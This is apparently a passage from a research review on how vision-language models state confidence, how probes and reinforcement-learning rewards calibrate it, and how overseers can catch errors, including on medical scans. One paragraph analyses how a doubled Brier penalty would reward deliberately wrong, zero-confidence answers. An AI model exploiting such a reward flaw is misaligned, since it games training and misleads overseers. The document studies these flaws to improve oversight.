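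Words in the question could give the label away, so the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for pairs where one wording led to a mirage and the other did not. Linear probes trained on these pairs were right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 65% and 52%. Without the matched pairs, the word-based classifier did better than linear probes of the same internal states (76% against 71% for Ovis, and 73% against 59% for Qwen).

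Another kind of probe used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image. It reached 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen overall, and up to 97% on questions about radiology images. These scores are less impressive than they look because the states from the run without the image included the model's reply, and the label depended on whether that reply mentioned a missing image. A developer who has already run the model twice could compare the two replies instead.

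The labels are also uncertain, because a model may guess correctly from the question and then confirm the guess from the picture, which would count as a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages occur because a model invents a picture internally for some questions and answers others from the text alone. Their evidence is that probes worked best on the radiology questions, whose text gave Ovis little help with the answer. They present this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it by altering the models.

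How a model spreads its attention over its inputs might also reveal a conflict. Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *C3PO*, expected attention to spread more widely, as a sign of confusion, when sources contradict each other. They measured the shares of attention going to text, sound and image in the middle layers of three models, and calculated the entropy of those shares, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. For example, shares of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of 0.57 bits, and shares of 70%, 15% and 15% give 1.18 bits.

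The researchers compared entropy for right and wrong answers in each model, once on conflicting inputs and once on complementary inputs. Entropy was significantly higher for the right answers in five of the six comparisons. The pooled difference was 0.43 standard deviations on conflicting inputs and 0.21 on complementary ones.

An overseer who treated wide attention as a sign of confusion would therefore tend to check the wrong replies. Narrow attention might be a better warning, which would fit the finding that 86 to 95% of errors came from following one source and ignoring the others. But the result is only a correlation, and easier items may both attract wider attention and produce more right answers. The measurement also left out video because of memory limits.

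### Accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence should reflect any signs of error in its internal states, but often it doesn't. Miao and Ungar (2026) examined why in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, using three families of text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly, and trained a probe to predict this rate from the internal state at the end of the prompt. In separate runs, they asked only how confident the model was that it could solve the problem, and trained another probe to predict the number it stated.

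In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Comparing ten directions for each quantity gave nearly the same result, with the two sets about as far apart as random ones.

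When Miao and Ungar asked the model only for its confidence, the two directions, calculated from averages of high and low cases, had a cosine of +0.26. When they asked it to solve the problem and state its confidence in the same reply, the directions became opposed, and the cosine was −0.63 in one layer. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. However, they took the internal states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction itself may be responsible.

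Next they adjusted the internal states along the confidence direction, by a different amount for each question, until the stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. Much of that gain comes from the accuracy probe, and a developer could give the probe's estimate directly to the overseer.

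This separation is only a hypothesis for VLMs. It would explain why Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 of Ferdous's image conditions while its token probabilities detected most errors. But a model that had merely learned to write "90%" would show the same pattern. A direct test would be to train both probes on questions about images and measure which signal changes when a false caption is added. Even the accuracy signal might fail on the five-legged animals, because a model that consistently misreads the picture may have no internal sign of the error.

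### Whether the information was hidden

Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model is already in its token probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small text-only model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It always answered "yes", although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe on its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" already gave an AUROC of 0.89. The scores favoured "yes" so strongly that the model gave that answer every time, and correcting for this bias raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

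Anyone who reports a hidden conflict in a VLM should therefore compare the probe with the token probabilities. For invented content, Huang and colleagues' method only slightly outperformed entropy, which suggests that most of the usable signal was already in those probabilities.

A model can have parts of the right answer in its internal states and still give a wrong one. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed VLMs pictures of cards with prices, weights and other properties, and asked for a set that met several conditions. Gemma 3 27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but chose a valid set from eight cards only 19.75% of the time. Probes could recover information about which cards belonged in the solution.

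*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) draws a similar distinction for text-only models. Probes detected corrupted calculation steps that the models' stated confidence did not reflect. The paper warns that reading a model's internal state is not the same as predicting what it will do.

Probes can also lose accuracy on new material. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on one set of trivia questions stayed well calibrated on a second set, but its calibration and ranking of answers got worse on two others. The probe still outperformed the stated confidence of the models, which were text-only. A developer who trained a probe on recoloured fruit would need to test it again on mismatched medical scans before an overseer relied on it there.

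## Training models to state doubt about what they see

A model's token probabilities or internal states may indicate an error even when it states 90% confidence. One remedy is to train the stated confidence directly. Several methods have greatly improved calibration on benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. It is less clear whether the trained confidence reflects what a model saw in a particular picture, and researchers have hardly tested these methods on conflicts between image and text.

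### What a single score leaves out

In the kind of reinforcement learning used here, a model answers each training question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, the confidence a model states makes no difference to the reward, and training gives it no reason to express doubt. RLCR, a method devised for text-only models, adds a penalty based on the Brier score. For an answer with confidence $c$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

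$$R = y - (c - y)^2.$$

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Its average penalty is 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%. Stating 60% gives the lowest average penalty, so the reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right.

A single confidence score for an answer about an image can conflate misperception with faulty reasoning. For example, a model adding the heights of two bars in a chart may misread a bar and add correctly, or read both bars correctly and add incorrectly. Training penalizes both mistakes equally. Occasionally the two mistakes cancel out, and training then rewards high confidence in a misread chart. An overseer who receives a score of 50% can't tell whether to check the image or the arithmetic.

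### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to give two scores. The model describes the image, reasons from its description and answers, then rates its description and its reasoning from 0 to 10. After dividing both ratings by 10, the method combines them with a harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\, c_{\text{vis}}\, c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}.$$

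If a model assigns a confidence of 0.2 to its description of an image and 1.0 to its reasoning, the harmonic mean of the two scores is 0.33. The ordinary average is 0.6, which is too high for an answer that depends on a doubtful description. In a comparison of four ways to combine the scores, the harmonic mean gave the lowest ECE, 0.098, and the ordinary average gave the highest, 0.145.

The harmonic mean does not follow from probability theory, though. If a description has an 80% chance of being right, the reasoning has an 80% chance of being right given a correct description, and the answer needs both, the answer has a 64% chance of being right. The harmonic mean gives 80%. Training can correct for this by lowering the two scores until the combined score matches the answer's accuracy, but then neither score can be read as a probability by itself.

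The visual score also needs a target, and the training data don't show whether each description is right. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate visual certainty from two measurements. For the first, they mask 80% of the image and measure how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. The second is the entropy $H$ of those probabilities with the full image. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, visual certainty is

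$$S = \log D_{\text{KL}} - \log H.$$

Suppose a model is describing a blue strawberry. It gives "blue" a probability of 90% and "red" 10% with the full image, but 20% and 80% with the masked one. The divergence is 1.15 and the entropy 0.325, so $S$ is 1.26. Now suppose it wrongly describes the strawberry as red, with a probability of 90% with the full image and 85% with the masked one. The entropy is the same, but the divergence is only 0.011, so $S$ falls to −3.40. A low score can therefore indicate that a description comes from a learned expectation. However, a correct description of an ordinary red strawberry could score just as low, because the model would also give "red" a high probability with the masked image.

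The method then rescales $S$ to a target $s$ between 0 and 1 by comparing each description with others in the same training batch. A description of average certainty gets a target of 0.5, however clear the images in the batch are. The main parts of the reward are

$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - s)^2.$$

For example, suppose the answer is wrong, the reasoning score is 1.0 and the target $s$ is 0.3. The reward is then −0.23 if the visual score is 0.2, and −1.94 if it is 0.9. A further adjustment increases the penalty for a bad answer by up to 10% on the words of the description with the least visual certainty.

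Doubling the Brier penalty makes the reward favour deliberately wrong answers on hard questions. A model that has a chance $p$ of being right and states exactly $p$ as its confidence earns $p(2p-1)$ on average from the first two terms, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Training doesn't seem to have produced much of this behaviour, since the 4-billion-parameter model became more accurate on all 13 benchmarks.

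### How much each part contributed

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models from 2025 on 12,000 visual reasoning problems. The table shows average results for the 4-billion-parameter model, including versions trained with only parts of the method.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| One score with a Brier penalty (RLCR) | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
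| Two scores, rewarded only through the combined score | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores, with a reward for matching visual certainty | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Nearly four fifths of the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) came from the older single-score method. Asking the model for two scores made almost no difference until the visual score had its own reward. That reward mainly helped the model separate right answers from wrong ones, which is more useful to an overseer than a lower ECE.

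Higher accuracy also explains much of the fall in ECE. If the untrained model was overconfident nearly everywhere, its average confidence was about 94%. A model with that average confidence and the trained model's accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.21. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence itself became more informative.

The 8-billion-parameter model improved similarly, with ECE falling from 0.401 to 0.071 and AUROC rising from 0.553 to 0.764. The gains were uneven. On the university-level questions in MMMU-Pro, the smaller model's ECE was still 0.335 after training, about the same as with the single-score method. On A-OKVQA, which uses everyday photographs, its ECE was already 0.022 before training.

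### Missing images and confident errors

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the trained confidence depended on the image by removing the images from DynaMath, a benchmark of mathematics problems with figures. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average confidence.

| Training | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| One score with a Brier penalty | 0.937 | 0.532 |
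| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

The reward did not directly train the model to give low confidence on a masked or missing image, so this result is encouraging. It would be easier to interpret alongside the model's accuracy on the same questions, because an average confidence of 0.218 is still too high if the model could almost never guess the answer. An average can also hide a minority of very confident replies. And a missing image is a much more obvious fault than a small detail the model has misread.

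Xiao and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 of the trained model's responses by hand. Among wrong answers with a combined confidence above 0.40, the most common cause was visual hallucination, where the model described something that wasn't there or misread what was. Faulty reasoning came next, and in the remaining cases the model relied on a learned expectation over the image. The visual score therefore missed many of the errors it was designed to catch. But 0.40 is a low threshold. A well-calibrated model should be wrong about 60% of the time when its confidence is 40%, so not all of these errors were failures of calibration.

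Most correct answers with confidence below 0.50 involved details that were ambiguous or hard to see. In these cases, the visual score was lower than the reasoning score, as it should be. In another set of 1,000 responses, people marked whether the model had read the image correctly. The untrained model gave high visual confidence either way, while the trained model's visual confidence was substantially lower when it had misread the image.

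### Training on damaged images

Another approach is to damage training images deliberately and teach the model to be less confident about them. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, reward the order of confidences instead of their exact values. Their method has two parts. The first compares eight answers to the same question and requires each right answer to have a confidence at least 0.05 above each wrong one:

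$$\ell_{\text{rank}} = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.05 - (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}})\bigr).$$

The second compares answers given with a clean image and with a damaged copy. Here $s$ is the severity of the damage, $m$ is the minimum gap and $\alpha$ sets how fast the required gap grows:

$$\ell_{\text{damage}} = \max\bigl(0,\; c_{\text{damaged}} - c_{\text{clean}} + m + \alpha s\bigr).$$

If the required gap is 0.10 and the model's stated confidence is 0.80 for the clean image and 0.78 for the damaged one, the penalty is 0.08.

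The table compares models trained only for correct answers with models also trained with both parts. The figures are averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Confidence training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe damage | ECE, clean | ECE, severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | No | 52.7% | 50.0% | 0.319 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Yes | 59.0% | 56.8% | 0.287 | 0.302 |
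| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | No | 63.0% | 61.8% | 0.323 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Yes | 64.3% | 62.4% | 0.270 | 0.294 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | No | 43.7% | 43.6% | 0.354 | 0.364 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Yes | 55.2% | 53.3% | 0.303 | 0.320 |

These averages only weakly support Cui and colleagues' conclusion that the second part teaches models to lower their confidence as the visual evidence weakens. Severe damage barely lowered accuracy, so there was little reason for confidence to fall. ECE also improved about as much on clean images as on severely damaged ones. In two of the models, accuracy on clean images rose by more than ECE fell, so if the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence on those images went up. ECE was still around 0.3 in every case.

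The first part alone raised accuracy in all three models but slightly worsened ECE in both Qwen models. It is meant to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Error-detection AUROC would measure this directly, but Cui and colleagues reported only accuracy, ECE and the Brier score. In a separate experiment with fixed levels of damage, training on mildly damaged images gave better calibration than training on heavily damaged ones, even when the test images were heavily damaged.

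### Noise on the object in question

In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add noise only to the object that a question is about. For a question about a steak, software finds and outlines the steak, and the plate stays clear. The more noise they add, the lower the confidence that the model learns to state. A label of 100% means no noise, 70% means 30% of the maximum number of noise steps, and 0% means the maximum.

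In training, the model first learns to reproduce these labels, and then to prefer each label $c$ over its opposite, $100\% - c$. The model learns nothing from the second stage when the label is 50%, because the label and its opposite are the same. The prompts ask how certain one should be about "the model's answer", because Zhao and colleagues found that asking a model about its own answer inflated its confidence.

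Four models from 2023 and 2024 answered questions about whether particular objects were in a picture. The hardest questions, from the adversarial part of the POPE benchmark, were about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. On these questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.477 to 0.395 in Qwen2-VL and from 0.185 to 0.129 in InternVL2. Stated confidence also agreed better with token probability, and in Qwen2-VL the rank correlation between them rose from 0.11 to 0.37.

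The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues counted a model as right if it gave the correct answer the highest confidence, and Qwen2-VL's accuracy on this measure rose from 4% to 72% with training. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would give about 50%, so before training the model probably gave both answers the same confidence in most cases, or gave no usable confidence values.

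Adding noise to the whole image did not improve calibration in Zhao and colleagues' method, but Cui and colleagues' ranking method also damaged the whole image and lowered ECE. The labels may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues' method assigns an exact confidence to each amount of noise, even if the object is still easy to recognize. The ranking method requires only a gap in confidence between clean and damaged images, and it also takes account of which answers were right. But the studies used different models and benchmarks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

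A model can also become more sensitive to image quality but stay badly calibrated. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of clean and noisy images, using the token probabilities of the whole reply as its confidence. Covering part of a figure lowered this confidence by 0.24 on their logarithmic scale before training and by 1.13 afterwards. But on competition mathematics problems with undamaged images, ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622, because the model was still confident about problems it usually got wrong.

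### Swapping the model's description

In an example from Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked about the age of a train station. Before training, it answered with 90% confidence that the station was built within the last decade. After training, it answered with 70% confidence that the station was old, which counted as correct, though its reasoning had described the station as probably not very old. The new confidence looks more sensible, but the reasoning doesn't support the answer.

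Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this connection, mainly in Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration. They had another model write five alternative versions of the visual description and of the reasoning, and substituted other candidate answers. They replaced one part at a time and recorded the model's probability for each confidence score from 0 to 10. They compared two sets of probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, and treated values up to 0.1 as nearly unchanged. The table shows how often swaps left the 4-billion-parameter model's confidence nearly unchanged on four mathematics benchmarks.

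| Part replaced | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share for visual descriptions rose only from 64–73% to 70–79%.

Yang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that a model's confidence is largely independent of what it has written. The test can't show this for visual descriptions, because the instructions required the alternative descriptions to stay consistent with the image and lead to the same answer. Confidence should stay about the same when one accurate description replaces another.

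The calculation also exaggerates the effect of training, because it averages the divergence of the trained model's two scores. If a new description changes only the visual score, the average is half the visual score's divergence, and more cases fall below 0.1. That threshold is also fairly generous. If the probability of a score of 9 falls from 90% to 60% and the probability of an 8 rises from 10% to 40%, the divergence is only 0.09. The results for swapped answers are more worrying, because two different answers to a mathematics problem usually can't both be right.

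### Hiding the reasoning

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues blocked the model from using parts of its own description and reasoning when it stated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid a quarter, half and then three quarters of the words. When they hid all of them, confidence rose again, and in the trained models it ended slightly higher than with nothing hidden.

Partly hidden reasoning may have lowered the model's confidence because the text was broken, which could explain the rise. With all of the reasoning hidden, the model still had the question, the image and its answer, which may be enough to judge many answers.

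The researchers also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the 4-billion-parameter model's replies before training and 57.2% after. They measured confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence that followed. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases before training and 49.0% after, and it did not consistently fall in either version of the model. A fall isn't always appropriate, since confidence can reasonably rise when a model rechecks its work and corrects a mistake.

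### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues call the model's description, reasoning and answer its trajectory, and propose a Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS) with two versions. TGS-self is the model's average confidence when its own description and reasoning are visible, minus its average confidence when they are hidden. If average confidence is 0.80 with them visible and 0.82 with them hidden, TGS-self is −0.02.

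TGS-pair compares a sound trajectory with a copy that contains one error, which may be a false visual observation, a mistake in the reasoning or a wrong answer. The score is the model's average confidence with the sound versions minus its average with the flawed ones, so a model that detects the errors should score well above zero. The test has 18,295 pairs for each kind of error.

| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
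|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| The same after VL-Calibration | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| The same after VL-Calibration | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

These are averages over ten benchmarks, so the ECEs differ slightly from those above. The trained 4-billion-parameter model's TGS-self was not significantly different from zero, and the 8-billion-parameter model's was significantly below zero, but only narrowly (p = 0.049).

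A TGS-self near zero doesn't prove that a model's reasoning has no effect on its confidence. If sound reasoning raises confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 in half of the cases and flawed reasoning lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 in the other half, the average change is zero even though confidence is responding as it should. A positive score can also be a bad sign if the reasoning makes the model more confident in wrong answers. Reporting the change separately for right and wrong answers would make the score much more useful.

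TGS-pair is the better test because the researchers know which version contains the error. A score of 0.053 means an error lowered confidence by only about five points. The errors were small, changing a median of 1.6% of the words in the visual descriptions. Still, when InternVL3.5-8B was given the image and both descriptions, it identified the false one in 75.5% of a sample of 400 pairs. A model of similar size could therefore detect many of the errors.

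### Whether confidence draws on the image directly

One reply to Yang and colleagues is that confidence doesn't need to depend on the written description, because a model can judge its answer against the image itself. The fall from 0.834 to 0.218 without images supports this reply, as does the experiment with hidden reasoning, in which the image stayed available. TGS-pair is also partly consistent with it. The researchers inserted a false visual observation but kept the correct answer, so a model that checked the answer against the image would have been right to stay confident.

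This reply works for a single score that rates the answer, but not for VL-Calibration's visual score, which is supposed to rate the description. Yang and colleagues measured that score for false observations. Vision was the weakest of the three categories, so a false observation lowered the smaller trained model's visual score by less than 0.053 on average.

The hand-marked responses seem to contradict this, because their visual scores were substantially lower when the model had misread the image. Both results make sense if the score mainly reflects how hard the picture is. Hard pictures would then produce more misreadings and lower scores, even if the model never checks a particular description against the image. Such a score could help an overseer decide which images to open, but it wouldn't show whether the model had read a given image correctly. A direct test would keep the description,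 reasoning and answer fixed, replace the image with one that contradicts them, and measure whether the visual score falls.

The improvement in calibration may also be narrower than results on the original benchmarks suggest. On questions about everyday photographs from the GQA benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that VL-Calibration slightly raised the 4-billion-parameter model's ECE, from 0.200 to 0.223, but lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.338 to 0.246. AUROC fell by 0.010 in both models, so their confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Many conflict experiments use similar photographs, so calibration learned mostly on mathematics problems may not carry over to them.

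### Tests on conflict

VL-Calibration, Ranking-Aware Calibration and the object-noise method were not tested on prompts that contradict the image, and their rewards don't cover this case. Given an image of a blue bus and a caption that calls it red, a model could give high visual and reasoning scores and have no score for its doubt about the caption.

A newer paper, *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing conflict with learned expectations. It trains models to state a confidence for each visual claim as well as for the whole answer. The reward is based on comparing these confidences with annotations of the image, and it also favours "I am not sure" when most of the model's eight attempts at a question are wrong. On POPE's adversarial questions, where a learned expectation favours the wrong answer, ECE was 0.085, compared with 0.272 after ordinary reinforcement learning.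 These questions still contain no false statement about the picture.

Other researchers have trained models on image-text conflict itself, but they rewarded answers instead of confidence. Popordanoska and colleagues taught models to report contradictions, and *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reduce invented answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARGO-VL*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on sets of four versions of the same question. The image and text are both right in one version, only one of them is right in two others, and neither supports the correct answer in the last. The model earns a reward for each correct response and an additional one for changing its behaviour correctly across the set, which means following whichever source is right and abstaining when neither is.

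After training, the model followed the image in 48.1% of cases where only the image was right, compared with 43.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. When both sources were wrong, it scored 98.2%, but this score also counts as correct any answer that matches neither source, even one the model made up and stated confidently. Jiang and colleagues did not measure stated confidence.

When only one of the image and text is right, a model may be unable to tell which from the inputs. It would then do better to state about 50% confidence than to pick a source, but a reward for correct answers alone doesn't encourage this. Adding a Brier penalty to the reward when training on these sets of four would encourage it. This training would also test whether a model can learn to lower its confidence when a caption contradicts the image and stay confident when the two agree.

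## Tests in medicine and in computer-using agents

A doctor may read a model's answer about a scan without examining the scan, and a customer may read an agent's message that it has booked a flight without examining the screen the agent saw. Several experiments in medicine have measured the model's confidence. Agents that operate computers usually report only that a task is done, so the useful measurements are how often these reports are false and how many of the false ones an automated checker accepts.

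### Overconfidence on medical images

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, argue that when a medical model barely uses the image, the only protection is a confidence score good enough to determine when the system should abstain. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested whether general-purpose models have such a score. They asked eight open models from 2024 and 2025 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other medical images from three public datasets. For the main results, they sampled 20 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence by how closely the answers agreed in meaning.

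| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| InternVL3 2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3 38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

Every model was overconfident by 19 to 34 points. In an example on the *Hallucination-Aware Calibration* project page, Qwen3-VL 8B reports with 95% confidence that a brain MRI has no abnormal findings, although the scan shows a tumour and swelling.

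Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL, accuracy and average confidence both rose by about nine points, so the gap between them hardly changed. Prompts can change how a model expresses confidence, but they add no evidence about the scan. Byun and colleagues also tried several, including requests for step-by-step reasoning and warnings of a penalty for wrong answers. Only asking for several candidate answers, each with its own confidence, helped consistently. On open-ended questions, that lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.356, which is still very high.

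### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction, worked much better than prompting. It uses labelled examples to fit a curve that converts a model's confidence into a probability of being right. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers.

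The correction can't help an overseer find the errors, though, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. On questions with fixed answers, Qwen3-VL 8B's agreement-based confidence had an AUROC of only 0.551. With an AUROC that low, a well-fitted curve would give nearly every answer the same probability, like the model in the opening example whose stated confidence was 90.5% on every report.

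To change the order, Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, $h$. It compares the meanings of ten answers to the original scan with those of ten answers to a slightly altered copy, and is higher when the answers seem less grounded in the image. The method combines $h$ with the original confidence $c$, using weights $a$, $b$ and $d$ fitted to labelled examples:

$$s(c,h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + bh + d)}}.$$

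Suppose the weights are 2, −1.5 and −0.5. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a hallucination score of 1 gets a corrected confidence of 0.48. A second answer with a confidence of 0.70 and a hallucination score of 0 gets 0.71, so it now ranks above the first.

Across all eight models, this raised AUROC by an average of 0.053, and by 0.073 on open-ended questions. On those questions, the AUROC of Qwen3-VL 8B's agreement-based confidence rose from 0.643 to 0.750. Gains were inconsistent on questions with fixed answers, where the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" was a better signal than the hallucination score. About 100 to 200 labelled examples were enough to fit the weights, but each hallucination score requires running the model 20 times.

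The fitted corrections transferred fairly well among the three datasets, but a different hospital's scanners and patients may be a harder test. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers, not models that write answers, on such shifts in retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays. Without any added calibration method, ECE rose in all 12 combinations of classifier and image type when the images came from other datasets, and the average rose from 0.067 to 0.195. One classifier's ECE on chest X-rays rose from 0.240 to 0.290 even though its accuracy improved from 65.8% to 79.2%.

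The calibration methods that did best on the original images were not reliably the best on the new ones. None of the 30 comparisons of the rankings showed a significant positive correlation. A hospital would therefore need to check calibration on its own images, even if a published method worked well elsewhere.

### Recolouring a scan to measure uncertainty

A chest X-ray is a grid of measured intensities, and software uses a colormap to turn each intensity into a shade of grey or a colour. Changing the colormap shouldn't change the answer to a question such as whether a lung has collapsed. In *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026) tested this on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B. They showed the models each image in grey and in five colour schemes, and told them to ignore the colours.

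Models can also change their answers when asked the same question twice, so the measure has to separate the two effects. If $p_k$ is the distribution of a model's answers under colormap $k$, $\bar{p}$ is the average of those distributions over $K$ colormaps, and $H$ is entropy, then

$$\text{MCD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

If a model always answers "yes" under three colormaps and always "no" under the other three, MCD is 0.693. If it answers "yes" half the time under every colormap, its answers are just as varied overall, but MCD is zero because the colormap doesn't affect how often it answers "yes".

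Vohra and colleagues tested four models on 64 chest X-rays and found that all four models' answers depended on the colormap. For Sonnet 4.6, at least one colormap reversed the majority answer on 29 of the X-rays, compared with about four expected from repeating the question alone. Qwen3-VL mostly reacted by abstaining, which it did on 8% of grey images and 27 to 38% of coloured ones. On 20 of the X-rays, Sonnet 4.6 answered consistently under each colormap but gave different answers under different colormaps. Its six answers about the grey version of each of these 20 all agreed, so an overseer who relied on repeated sampling would have found no sign of doubt.

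Recolouring can therefore be used to measure uncertainty, since more disagreement between the answers for different colours means less confidence in the grey answer, but it was a poor guide to errors. The researchers compared ranking answers by this disagreement with ranking them by disagreement among repeated answers to the grey image, using six answers for each method. Recolouring was reliably better in only one of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the medical images, stated confidence from a single reply did slightly better than recolouring in every case, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

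Ta and colleagues, in contrast, saw gains from adding noise to images. Noise may hide details that were already hard to see, while these colormaps preserve the order of brightness. The chest X-ray test also had few images, and its labels came from software that reads radiology reports, so some apparent errors may be wrong labels.

### When the clinical notes contradict the scan

Medical records create image-text conflicts when a report is out of date or belongs to another patient. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether chest X-rays were normal. When they replaced the accompanying clinical text with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. When they replaced the X-ray instead and kept the text, both models still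 scored 82%.

GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text alone, so if it had ignored the X-ray, its accuracy with the wrong patient's text would have been about 17%. The X-ray thus had almost no influence on the answers. Following the text may be reasonable, because GPT-5 was right only 67% of the time from the image alone. If the two sources were independent and the reliability of each didn't vary from case to case, a Bayesian reasoner would also follow the text whenever they disagreed. But its confidence would be only 71%, compared with 91% when they agreed. Restrepo and colleagues recorded answers but not confidence, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 became less sure when the sources disagreed.

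GPT-5 was good at ignoring plainly irrelevant text. Adding five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered its accuracy only from 86% to 84%. Text that looks relevant is a bigger problem. In *MC-CXR* (2026), which tested ten models on chest X-rays, rewritten earlier reports changed 60.9% of answers, and a rewritten reason for the scan changed 45.6%. When misleading text changed an answer, the new answer matched the text's false label 74.6% of the time. For misleading images, the figure was 17.6%, so the images usually didn't steer the models to a particular error.

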